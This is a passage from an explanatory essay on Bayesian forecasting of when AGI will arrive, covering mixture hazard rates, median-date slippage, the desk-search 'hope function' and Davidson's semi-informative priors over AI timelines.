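| 0 | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
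| 100 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Without the "never" hypothesis, the yearly chance levels off at 1%, the rate under the slow hypothesis. With it, the yearly chance keeps falling towards zero, the rate under "never". The starting weight on "never" affects how soon the two columns separate, but any weight above zero leads to the same limit.

Engineers describe a mixture's hazard rate as converging to that of the "strongest" population, the one that fails least often. In AGI forecasting, the equivalent of that population is the hypothesis on which AGI is hardest to build. In *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (2005), Finkelstein and Esaulova credit Clarotti and Spizzichino (1990) with this result for constant rates. Block and colleagues later extended it to rates that change over time but approach constants.

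The gamma mixture spreads belief over all positive rates and gives no weight to AGI never arriving, so AGI arrives eventually with probability 1. The hazard rate $a/(b+t)$ still tends to zero, because however low a rate is, the forecaster gives some weight to even lower ones.

Finkelstein and Esaulova show that the long-run behaviour of such a mixture depends only on the starting belief about rates near zero. If the density there is positive and finite, the hazard rate eventually approaches $1/t$. Ord gets the same answer by spreading belief evenly between zero and some maximum rate. Two people could disagree widely about how likely a rate of 5% or 10% is and still converge on about 1% a year after a century or more.

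The convergence offers limited reassurance, because forecasters know least about the lowest rates. Ord points out that ruling out every rate below some small positive value eventually brings back ordinary memoryless waiting, in which the yearly chance stays constant. That assumption hardly affects the yearly chance in the next few years, but it greatly affects the chance of AGI in the 23rd century.

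### How far the median date moves

Forecasters often give a median date, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. How far should that date move if AGI has not arrived?

If the rate is known and constant, the median date for AGI moves one year later for every year that passes without it. At a continuous rate of 5% a year, the median is always about 14 years away.

In the gamma mixture, the median date after $t$ years is the date $m$ at which $S(m)$ is half of $S(t)$. Solving for $m$ gives

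$$m = 2^{1/a}(b+t) - b$$

Each year without AGI therefore moves the median date later by $2^{1/a}$ years. When $a = 1$, the date moves two years, one because a year has passed and one because the forecaster now expects a longer wait. All the rows in the next table start from an average rate of 5%.

| Belief about the rate | Rate after 20 years | Median wait at the start | Median further wait after 20 years | Slip per year waited |
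|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5% | 14 years | 14 years | 1 year |
| $a = 4$, $b = 80$ | 4% | 15 years | 19 years | 1.2 years |
| $a = 1$, $b = 20$ | 2.5% | 20 years | 40 years | 2 years |
| $a = 0.5$, $b = 10$ | 1.7% | 30 years | 90 years | 4 years |

Ord derives an equivalent rule by starting from the assumption that the median time remaining is always $q$ times the time already elapsed. The survival function must then fall as a power of time, with exponent $\ln 2/\ln(1+q)$. If the exponent is $a$, then $1+q = 2^{1/a}$, the same factor as above. Ord prefers medians to averages because the average wait is infinite for exponents of 1 or less and depends entirely on stretches of time far longer than anyone has observed.

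Ord told Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that 2038 was a median date for transformative AI, a term Ord uses for something close to superintelligence. Five years without it would move that date to 2043 at a known rate, to 2048 with $a = 1$ and to 2058 with $a = 0.5$. These later dates are not Ord's predictions, which would also depend on what else happened in those five years.

The running example moves much further, because it includes a hypothesis under which AGI never comes:

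| Years without AGI | Median date | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 33 | 33 years |
| 1 | year 39 | 38 years |
| 5 | year 65 | 60 years |
| 10 | year 97 | 87 years |
| 20 | year 151 | 131 years |

Ten years without AGI make the median arrival date 64 years later. At the start, the fast hypothesis supplies most of the 50% chance needed to reach the median. After ten years it has lost half its weight, and the slow hypothesis, at 1% a year, has to supply the rest. If "never" is left out and the weight is split evenly between "fast" and "slow", the median moves less, from between years 17 and 18 to between years 47 and 48. With "never" included, there is no median date after 70 years without AGI, because "never" then has more than half the weight.

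After ten years without AGI, the forecaster's median arrival date moves from year 33 to year 97, while the chance of arrival by year 33 falls from 50% to 29%. The median exaggerates the loss of confidence because the survival curve is nearly flat around 50%, so a small drop in probability corresponds to many years.

Some people skip the starting belief and guess that the wait will last as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist Richard Gott defended a rule of this kind, partly by treating the present as a random moment in the lifetime of the thing observed. Ord shows that the guess is too high exactly as often as it is too low, even for human lifespans, where it is a bad guess because it implies that a five-year-old has about five years left and a 90-year-old has another 90. A forecaster who knows anything about the shape of the survival curve can do better.

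### "Always 20 years away"

People often complain that the forecast date for AGI keeps getting later. Suppose someone who thought in 2006 that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years says the same in 2026. Critics may take this as proof that the original forecast was worthless.

If "probably" meant just over even odds, the two forecasts are consistent with a known chance of about 3.5% a year. Someone who was sure of that rate should keep saying "about 20 years" for as long as AGI fails to arrive. But nobody knows the rate, and someone who allowed for that, starting with $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, would have said 20 years in 2006 and should say 40 in 2026 if all they had learned was that AGI hadn't arrived. To say 20 again, they would need some other reason for optimism, such as progress in AI since 2006.

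Proschan's theorem leads us to expect the forecast date to recede. If no hypothesis has a rising hazard rate, the median remaining wait can't get shorter while AGI fails to arrive, so the median date must move at least a year later with each year that passes. Under those conditions, a forecaster who kept the same date for 20 years would need to justify that more than one who kept moving it later.

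Missed dates still count against a forecaster, but missing a median date is only as bad as losing a coin toss. Suppose someone gives even odds of AGI within 20 years, three times in a row, and each time AGI doesn't arrive in time. A sound forecaster would have that record one time in eight. If the forecasts had been 90% instead, the chance would be one in a thousand.

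## When can the yearly chance rise while belief in AGI falls?

In the running example, each year without AGI lowers both the probability that AGI will ever arrive and the chance that it arrives in the next year. In other cases, the first falls while the second rises. The same thing can happen when someone searches a desk for a lost letter, since each empty drawer can make it less likely that the letter is in the desk at all but more likely that it is in the next drawer.

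### The desk problem

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) ask readers to imagine looking for an important letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else otherwise. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that it's in the next drawer?

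Let $L_0$ be the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, $n$ the number of drawers and $i$ the number you have found empty. If the letter is in the desk, the chance of finding the first $i$ drawers empty is $(n-i)/n$. If it is elsewhere, you are certain to find them empty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the letter is in the desk:

$$L_i = \frac{L_0\,\frac{n-i}{n}}{L_0\,\frac{n-i}{n} + (1-L_0)} = \frac{L_0\,(n-i)}{n - iL_0}$$

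The $n-i$ unopened drawers share this probability equally, so the chance for the next drawer is

$$N_i = \frac{L_i}{n-i} = \frac{L_0}{n - iL_0}$$

Each empty drawer makes the denominator of $N_i$ smaller and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises. The probability that the letter is elsewhere, $1-L_i$, is $n(1-L_0)/(n-iL_0)$, which has the same denominator and so rises in proportion to $N_i$.

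| Empty drawers | In the desk | In the next drawer | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 67% |

One student got these figures without algebra by picturing ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers in the desk and two outside it. Opening an empty drawer removes one place. After four empty drawers, six places are left, four of them in the desk, so the chances are 4/6 for the desk and 1/6 for the next drawer.

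Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11 one morning. The geneticist was putting bottles of fruit flies to sleep and examining them, and if he was interrupted, the flies would wake up and escape. By 10:30 he was right to think the dean was less likely to call at all, and also right to be more nervous that a call would interrupt the next bottle.

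Before the search starts, each drawer has the same 10% chance of holding the letter, so the later drawers are no better places to look, even though the chance for the next drawer rises as earlier ones turn out to be empty. In a Graham Greene novel, guests at a party take turns to pull six crackers, one of which may contain a bomb. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will get worse. If the chance that there is a bomb is 50%, each turn carries the same 1 in 12 risk before anyone pulls a cracker. The risk to the next guest rises only once the earlier ones have survived.

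### How people answer

Falk and colleagues tried the problem on 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and the rest in their last year of high school. They also used a version in which a tourist waits at a bus stop late at night. The bus has a 60% chance of still running, and if it is, it will come within the next half hour. Each student answered one question about the whole search or wait and another about the next drawer or the next five minutes. One question asked for numbers and the other only for the direction of change.

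None of the 61 gave a correct set of numbers, but 35 correctly had the long-run chance falling and 27 correctly had the short-run chance rising. Only 12 got both directions right.

Two-thirds of the answers came from holding one probability fixed. Some students kept the desk's probability at 80% as drawers turned up empty, which makes the next drawer's probability too high. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the desk's probability for every empty one, which gives 40% after four drawers instead of 67%. Several defended the fixed number by comparing the search to a lottery or to the sexes of successive babies. All had taken some introductory statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they had misapplied the lesson that past coin tosses don't affect later ones. The students also seemed to think of the 80% as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than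 as a description of what they knew.

Students did better with a slightly different story, in which the desk has ten drawers, two are locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. The numbers are the same as before, but students can now see that the missing 20% is the chance that the letter is in a locked drawer. Of 54 students, 18 got this version right. In a later group of 109, 48 were right about the unlocked drawers as a whole and 73 about the next drawer.

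All 163 then tried the bus problem in its original form, and none solved it. Falk and colleagues think this is because a bus stop has nothing like a locked drawer. The bus problem would match the new desk problem if the bus were certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20 and the tourist gave up at midnight. Few people would think to replace "the bus may not be running" with "the bus may come after I have left".

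### Searching the same drawer twice

The chance for the next drawer rises because the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. Suppose instead that she immediately forgets which drawers she has tried. If the letter is in the desk, each attempt has one chance in eight, no matter how many have failed. Her belief that it is in the desk then falls more slowly, to 70% after four failed attempts and 61% after seven. But her chance of success on the next attempt also falls, from 10% to 8.8% and then 7.6%. The fixed one-in-eight chance corresponds to the constant yearly chance in the running example.

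For AGI, much depends on whether each failure leaves fewer approaches to try. If researchers are crossing approaches off a limited list, they are like the careful searcher. They are closer to the professor if each year is a new attempt with the same chance of success.

Falk and colleagues also mention, but don't work through, an in-between case in which the searcher may overlook a letter that is there. Similarly, an approach to AGI might fail on one decade's computers but work on the next decade's. If the searcher has a 50% chance of missing the letter in the right drawer, the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises only from 5% to 7.7% after seven failed searches. After all eight fail, the letter is still 67% likely to be in the desk.

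### Years as drawers

Gwern Branwen applied the desk problem to AI in the 2011 LessWrong thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, after working it through with another user, nialo. The same calculation appears in Branwen's essay *Charity is not about Helping*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is possible, and that if it is possible, it will arrive between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. Each of those years corresponds to a drawer that can be searched. The remaining 10% chance, that AI is impossible, corresponds to the locked drawers and is equivalent to about 11 imaginary years after 2100 that nobody can search.

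If no AI has arrived by 2050, belief that it is possible has fallen only from 90% to 82%. A forecaster who made the students' mistake of subtracting the probability assigned to the years already past would put it at 45%. Belief is still 47% in 2090, then drops sharply to 15% in 2098 and 8% in 2099. Meanwhile, the yearly chance rises from 0.9% at the start to 1.6% in 2050, 4.7% in 2090 and 8% in 2099.

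Branwen was answering people who mock old predictions of AI. The calculation implies that decades without AI should only modestly lower a forecaster's belief that AI is possible, unless the forecaster was confident of an early date.

Another commenter in the thread kept the 90% but changed the curve. One version was a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. After a request for a curve more natural for waiting times, the commenter tried a constant hazard rate, with an average wait of 50 years from 2000. The last version split the work into five consecutive steps averaging ten years each. The thread gives beliefs for selected years, and the other figures below follow from the same assumptions. Each cell shows belief that AI is possible, then the chance of AI in the coming year.

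| No AI by | Equal years | Bell curve | Constant rate | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86%, 1.2% | 90%, 0.5% | 83%, 1.6% | 88%, 1.8% |
| 2050 | 82%, 1.6% | 82%, 6.5% | 77%, 1.5% | 80%, 3.1% |
| 2070 | 73%, 2.4% | 17%, 3.6% | 69%, 1.4% | 61%, 3.1% |
| 2090 | 47%, 4.7% | both near 0 | 60%, 1.2% | 33%, 2.0% |

Belief in AGI falls in every column. The yearly chance rises throughout with equal years. With a constant rate, it falls throughout, and belief is still 55% in 2099. With the bell curve, the yearly chance rises to nearly 9% in the late 2050s and then drops. It also rises and then falls in the five-step version, but the peak is lower and the rise and fall are spread over more years.

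Equal years and the bell curve give the same belief in 2050 because both put half their probability before then, and belief depends only on how much probability lies in the years already passed. The yearly chance depends on how much probability falls in each year, and around 2050 the bell curve puts four times as much in each year as equal years does. By 2070 the bell curve has almost no probability left, so belief is down to 17%. A wider bell curve, which the commenter fitted to a survey with a median date of 2050 and a 10% chance by 2028, leaves belief at 52% in 2070.

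Adding steps makes belief in AGI drop faster because the separate delays partly average out. The average arrival date is the same with one step or five, but the standard deviation falls from 50 years to about 22. When a forecast gives a narrower range of dates, belief falls more if those dates pass without AGI. By 2150, it is about 30% with one step and under 1% with five.

A forecaster can therefore easily protect a favourite belief by putting most of the probability late. Branwen discusses this problem using the example of Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to study proteins. If the project was expected to run for 20 years, with a 90% chance of an important discovery at some point, 11 years without one should lower that chance to about 80%. Supporters could reply that discoveries were always likely to come near the end. Branwen asks whether they would have argued that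 before they saw the calculation. An AGI forecaster with a steeply rising curve should be able to answer the same question.

### The condition for a rise

The variance formula for the mixture's hazard rate covers all of these cases. The yearly chance rises when the average increase in the hazard rates under the separate hypotheses is greater than the variance between those rates.

Suppose there are just two hypotheses, one on which AGI is possible, with hazard rate $h(t)$, and one on which it never comes. The condition then simplifies to

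$$\frac{h'(t)}{h(t)} > w_{\text{never}}(t)\,h(t)$$

where $h'(t)$ is the rate at which $h$ is rising and $w_{\text{never}}(t)$ is the current weight on "never". The left side is the growth of the hazard rate as a proportion of itself. If AGI has a 2% yearly chance should it be possible, and "never" has a weight of 20%, the right side is 0.4%. A rise from 2% to just over 2.008% in a year is enough to push the overall chance up. While the yearly chance is low, then, even slight acceleration outweighs the growing doubt.

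With a constant rate, the left side is zero, so any weight on "impossible" makes the yearly chance fall. With equal years, $h(t)$ is one divided by the number of years left before the deadline, so it rises at a rate of $h(t)^2$ and the left side equals $h(t)$. The right side is $h(t)$ times the weight on "impossible", which is below 1, so the yearly chance rises right up to the deadline. With the bell curve, the yearly chance starts to fall in about 2059. The hazard rate if AI is possible is then about 14% and growing by a little over 5% a year. The weight on "impossible" has reached 38%, and 38% of 14% is also a little over 5%, so the two sides are equal.

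The yearly chance cannot keep rising for ever if "never" has any starting weight, because the probability of no AGI would eventually fall below that weight, which is impossible. In the desk problem, the rise ends abruptly after the eighth empty drawer because no drawers are left to open.

A reversal can happen without a never component. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) prove exactly when pooling two groups whose failure rates never fall produces a falling rate. Their condition is the variance rule for two components. They also show that adding a small share of items with a constant failure rate can reverse the trend for most rising curves in common use, at least from some point on. They construct an unusual curve for which this doesn't happen.

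In one of Gurland and Sethuraman's examples, 95% of the items have a failure rate that starts at 20 per unit of time and grows exponentially, while the other 5% have a constant rate of 1. The pooled rate starts to fall when only about a tenth of the main group has failed, because the rates are so far apart that their variance nearly cancels the growth from the beginning. In another example, the main group is 70% of the items and its rate climbs less steeply. There the pooled rate starts to fall when about half of that group has failed. Gurland and Sethuraman warn that an engineer who pools such data could conclude that parts are not wearing out when most of them are.

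The same thing can happen to an AGI forecaster who is nearly sure that progress is accelerating. Such a forecaster might put 95% on a hypothesis where the yearly chance starts at 1% and roughly doubles every decade, and 5% on one where it stays at 0.1%. The overall yearly chance is then 3.8% after 20 years without AGI and peaks at about 11% after 41. The starting weights implied only a 14% chance of going 41 years without AGI, and by then the weight on the constant hypothesis has risen from 5% to 35%. After 60 years the overall yearly chance is 0.2%, because almost all the weight is now on the constant hypothesis.

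### AGI as several achievements

Building AGI may require several separate things, such as reliable memory and the ability to learn a new job from a few examples. Davidson extends the model of research as a series of trials so that researchers must meet several goals, each with its own unknown chance of success. In a variant, they must meet the goals in a fixed order.

Two goals are enough to see the effect. Take a forecaster whose belief about each goal is the gamma distribution with $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, so that each has an average rate of 5% a year at the start. Treat the goals as independent. The chance of having met any one goal after $t$ years is $t/(20+t)$, and AGI needs both:

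$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = \left(\frac{t}{20+t}\right)^2, \qquad h(t) = \frac{2t}{(20+t)(20+2t)}$$

| Years without AGI | Yearly rate, one goal | Yearly rate, two goals | Chance that one of the two is already met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 33% |
| 14 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 58% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 91% |

With two goals, the rate starts at zero because researchers can't meet both in the first instant. It then rises as they become more likely to have met one of them. From about the 14th year it slowly falls, because the longer the remaining goal goes unmet, the harder it seems.

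Requiring a second goal matters most in the early years. It cuts the chance of AGI in the first 20 years from 50% to 25%, but after a century without AGI it hardly changes the yearly rate. Davidson reports the same pattern in the full model, where separate goals lower the probability of AGI in the early decades but have little effect on the estimate for 2036. Davidson's explanation is that the model makes no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had reached by 2020.

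In the LessWrong commenter's five-step model, the yearly chance of AI also rises and then falls. The forecaster knows how long each step takes on average, so if AI is possible, its hazard rate keeps climbing towards 10% a year. The overall yearly chance eventually falls only because the forecaster started with a 10% probability that AI is impossible. In the two-goal model, the forecaster gives no weight to "impossible", but the rate still falls because the forecaster doesn't know how hard each goal is.

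A forecaster who could check which goals had been met would not need to use the average. After 50 years without AGI, they would put the rate at 1.4% a year if they knew that one goal had been met. If neither had been met, the rate would be zero at that point and then start to climb again.

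## How much do the years since 1956 count against AGI?

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI. To work out how much those years should count against AGI, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI has arrived. They hear nothing about chess programs, chatbots or anything else the field has produced. Davidson asked what chance this person should give AGI of arriving by the end of 2036.

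His central estimate in 2021 was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. Those figures are now out of date because six of the 16 years have passed, but the method still works, and anyone can rerun it from a later date.

### Why Laplace's rule fails

An obvious first attempt is Laplace's rule of succession, with each calendar year as a draw. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives 2021 a chance of 1 in 66, 2022 a chance of 1 in 67, and so on. The probability of getting through all 16 years without AGI is

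$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 0.80$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Laplace's rule is too optimistic about the early years of research. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten, but as Davidson points out, researchers rarely reach highly ambitious goals within a decade. Under the rule, a forecaster's only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it didn't come in earlier years. Someone who also expected a hard problem from the start has a further reason for doubt, and should end up below 20%.

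### Four inputs

Like Laplace, Davidson assumes repeated trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster set four inputs. The trial definition and the start date determine how many failures there have been. For now, a trial is a calendar year and the count starts in 1956. The other two inputs are the *first-trial probability* of success and the number of *virtual successes*, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success on later trials.

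The odd name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule. A forecaster would get the same answers by simple counting if they had already seen one success and one failure before the first real draw. Davidson's forecaster starts with a longer imaginary record. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, it contains one success and 299 failures, and each real failure makes it longer. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $n$ failed trials

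$$P(\text{success on the next trial}) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $v$ plays the same role as $a$ in the gamma mixture, so a small value means fast updating. If the chance of success starts at 1 in 100 per year, 50 years without success lower it to 1 in 600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1 in 150 with one, and 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1 in 600 was much too large, because 50 years of failure are not very surprising at 1 in 100. He thought the drop to 1 in 105 was too small. He favoured values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1. With $v = 1$, a first-trial probability of 1 in $N$ means an even chance of success within the first $N-1$ trials.

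The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson's best guess was 1 in 300, within a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He mainly compared AGI with other ambitious goals that serious scientific fields have pursued, listing 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate was a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300.

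A second comparison, with technologies that transformed work and society, gives an upper limit on the chance of AGI. Davidson suggests two examples, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions, and assumes that such changes are more likely in years of faster technological progress. This puts the chance of one in a year like 1957 between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40, and AGI can't be more likely than the whole class. He also considers giving other ambitious technologies now in development the same odds as AGI. If those odds were above about 1 in 100, the method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. He gives the least weight to a comparison with famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He considers all these arguments fairly weak.

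*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide by the research group Epoch AI, mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure was his probability of AGI by 2036 when he counted in calendar years. A first-trial probability of 4% would have implied a 73% chance of AGI by the end of 2020.

### The record to 2020 and to 2026

With one virtual success, the chance of $n$ failures in a row has the same form as the gamma mixture's survival function with $a = 1$. If $b = N - 1$, it is

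$$S(n) = \frac{b}{b+n}$$

Take a forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 and a weight of 20% on AGI being impossible. Here $b$ is 99, so the chance of 64 failures, if AGI is possible, is 99/163, or 0.607. By the end of 2020, the weight on "impossible" is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.607} \approx 0.29$$

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, on a demanding definition, there will have been 70 failures. The chance of that is 99/169, or 0.586, which raises the weight to 30%. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The figures for 2020 match Davidson's published figures, and the rest follow from the same formula.

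| First-trial probability | "Impossible", end of 2020 | "Impossible", end of 2026 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 21% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% | 24% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 30% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% | 38% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 52% | 54% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 69% | 5.9% | 3.5% |

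Seventy years without AGI count heavily only against people who expected it quickly. A forecaster in 1956 who put the first-year chance at 1 in 300 would have given an 81% chance of getting this far without AGI, assuming AGI is possible. The record therefore multiplies that forecaster's odds of "impossible" by only about 1.2, compared with almost 9 for someone who started at 1 in 10. The last column is lower than the one before it mainly because only 10 years are left until 2036 instead of 16.

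As the first-trial probability increases, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises and then falls. Someone who began at 1 in 10 now gives AGI by 2036 a lower chance than someone who began at 1 in 50, because so much of the first person's belief has moved to "impossible".

Davidson took these large shifts as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1 in 20. A forecaster may fairly object that a few decades of failure can't prove so much. But if "67% impossible" looks absurd only because today's AI is impressive, the objection relies on evidence that the person in isolation doesn't have.

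The years without AGI also change the weights on different first-trial probabilities. Davidson gave equal weight to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, leaving out "impossible". The chances of 64 failures are 0.123, 0.607 and 0.940 respectively, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. By the end of 2026 the weight on 1 in 1,000 reaches 57%, and the other two hardly change. Someone who kept the weights equal in 2020 would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 9.5%, compared with 5.4% using the new weights.

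People sometimes argue that AGI must be very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for so long. The model gives that argument limited support. We can see how limited by comparing forecasters who learn from the 64 failures with forecasters who treat the first-trial probability as a known rate and learn nothing:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, ignoring the failures | AGI by 2036, after updating on them |
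|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Anyone who put the probability at 1.5% in 2020 would have put it at 1.6% before counting any failures. Their doubt came from believing that AGI would probably take many centuries, and the years without AGI since 1956 added almost nothing to that doubt.

### Years, researchers or computing power

Calendar years are an odd measure of effort because the field has grown so much. It may have had about ten people in 1956, while more than 22,000 AI researchers published work in 2019. Davidson therefore also ran the model using amounts of research and computing power instead of years.

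The research clock counts percentage increases in the total research done so far, for a reason that comes from economics. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, $L$ the number of researchers and $R$ the total researcher-years to date. A common model of research has

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\phi}, \qquad \phi < 1$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is positive, earlier progress makes later research more productive, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Solving the equation shows that $A$ is proportional to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$. With $\phi = 0.5$, for example, a 1% increase in total research always improves the technology by about 2%. If each 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1% increase in total research.

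If research grows at a steady exponential rate, every year contains the same number of trials. Davidson counted a year of 4.3% growth, the average for US research since 1930, as one trial. In his preferred source, the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly two and a half trials. That gives about 160 failed trials by 2020 and another 40 trials by 2036. If the first trial had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the chance of success in those 40 trials is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, about twice the result when each calendar year counts as one trial.

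A faster clock adds past failures as well as future chances, so there is a limit to how much it can help. If there have been $k$ trials a year since 1956 and that continues, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is

$$\frac{16k}{b + 80k}$$

This probability stays below 16/80, or 20%, however large $k$ is. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly 20%. With one virtual success, a forecaster can go above 20% only if trials become more frequent over time or the count starts later than 1956.

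One way to count trials treats each year of work by one researcher as a trial, with no allowance for diminishing returns, so trials accumulate faster as the field grows. Davidson rejected it because, after 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, a forecaster using it would still think AGI as likely as ever to arrive the following year.

The computing-power clock counts increases in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system. In the simple version Davidson describes, each 20% increase is one trial, and the first trial again has a 1 in 300 probability of success. The 20% comes from an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in the same period, so a 1% increase in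 research seemed to be worth about 5% more computing. On that estimate, the 4% research growth that counts as one trial is worth about 20% more computing.

The count starts from the amount of computing one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of about $10^{11}$, and OpenAI had spent some \$4.6 million on computing for its language model GPT-3. The largest run therefore used $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ times the starting amount, which equals 223 successive increases of 20%, each counted as a trial. Davidson expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If spending on the largest run also reached \$1 billion, that would add about 55 trials and give a 9.5% chance of AGI.

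His published estimates for 2036, all made in 2021, were:

| Clock | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The central figure for computing power is above 9.5% because it averages this method with three others, two of which start the count much later.

To combine the clocks, Davidson gave each a starting weight of 30%, put the other 10% on "impossible", and then updated the weights to reflect the failure to build AGI by 2020. This produced the 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and a 20% probability by 2100. When he also ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, the 8% fell to 4.6%.

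### If the early years had no chance

If early computers were too weak for AGI, the count of failures should start later. Davidson estimates that a machine with roughly the brain's processing power first became affordable, at \$1 billion, in about 2000. Counting from then gives only 20 failures by 2020. At a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, starting in 2000 rather than 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%, and a 20% initial weight on "impossible" grows to 23% instead of 29%. At 1 in 300, the later start raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the early failures had lowered it very little.

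Someone could also argue for starting the count much earlier, because people have always tried to save themselves work. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. But technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, those extra trials lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 5%.

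A threshold has its greatest effect on the computing-power clock. Suppose the first AGI needs at least as much processing power as a brain, and developers must run it for about two weeks to find its faults. A colleague estimates that matching the brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, which would put the threshold at about $10^{21}$ operations. GPT-3 used $3 \times 10^{23}$, about 300 times as much. About 192 of the 223 trials between 1956 and GPT-3 took place below the threshold, and if none of those could have succeeded, only about 31 failures count.

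Davidson used this threshold in one of two estimates based on biology. The *lifetime anchor* gives an even chance of AGI by the time a single training run uses as much computing as a brain does in its first 30 years, about $10^{24}$ operations. It counts failures from 1956. The *evolutionary anchor* gives an even chance of AGI by the time a run uses as much computing as all our ancestors' nervous systems did, which another colleague put at $10^{41}$ operations. It counts failures only above $10^{21}$ operations.

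AGI looks much harder under the evolutionary anchor than under the lifetime anchor, yet the evolutionary anchor gave a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% compared with 12%. The lifetime anchor had implied roughly even odds of AGI by 2020, so the absence of AGI by then raised a 20% weight on "impossible" to about a third. Under the evolutionary anchor, it raised that weight only to 22%.

Instead of repeated trials, a third model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 tenfold increases in computing between $10^{21}$ and $10^{41}$, 4% for each, and leaves 20% for anything beyond. Davidson calls it *log-uniform* because the spread is even on a logarithmic scale. The model works like the desk problem with 20 drawers and a 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere, so the chance for the next step rises with each failure, whereas it falls under the two anchors. The table gives the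 chance that the next tenfold increase produces AGI, if none has arrived so far.

| Largest run so far (operations) | Lifetime anchor | Evolutionary anchor | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| $10^{26}$ | 2.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| $10^{31}$ | 2.3% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| $10^{36}$ | 2.0% | 2.8% | 10% |
| $10^{40}$ | 1.9% | 2.5% | 17% |

In 2020 the evolutionary and log-uniform models gave nearly the same chance of success at the next step, and their forecasts diverge only after many more failures. The log-uniform model gave the highest chance of AGI by 2036, about 22%. Davidson thought it suited people who are confident that AGI will arrive by the time a training run matches evolution's $10^{41}$ operations. Without that confidence, a forecaster has no reason to assume a limit on how much computation AGI could require.

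### The computing-power clock after GPT-3

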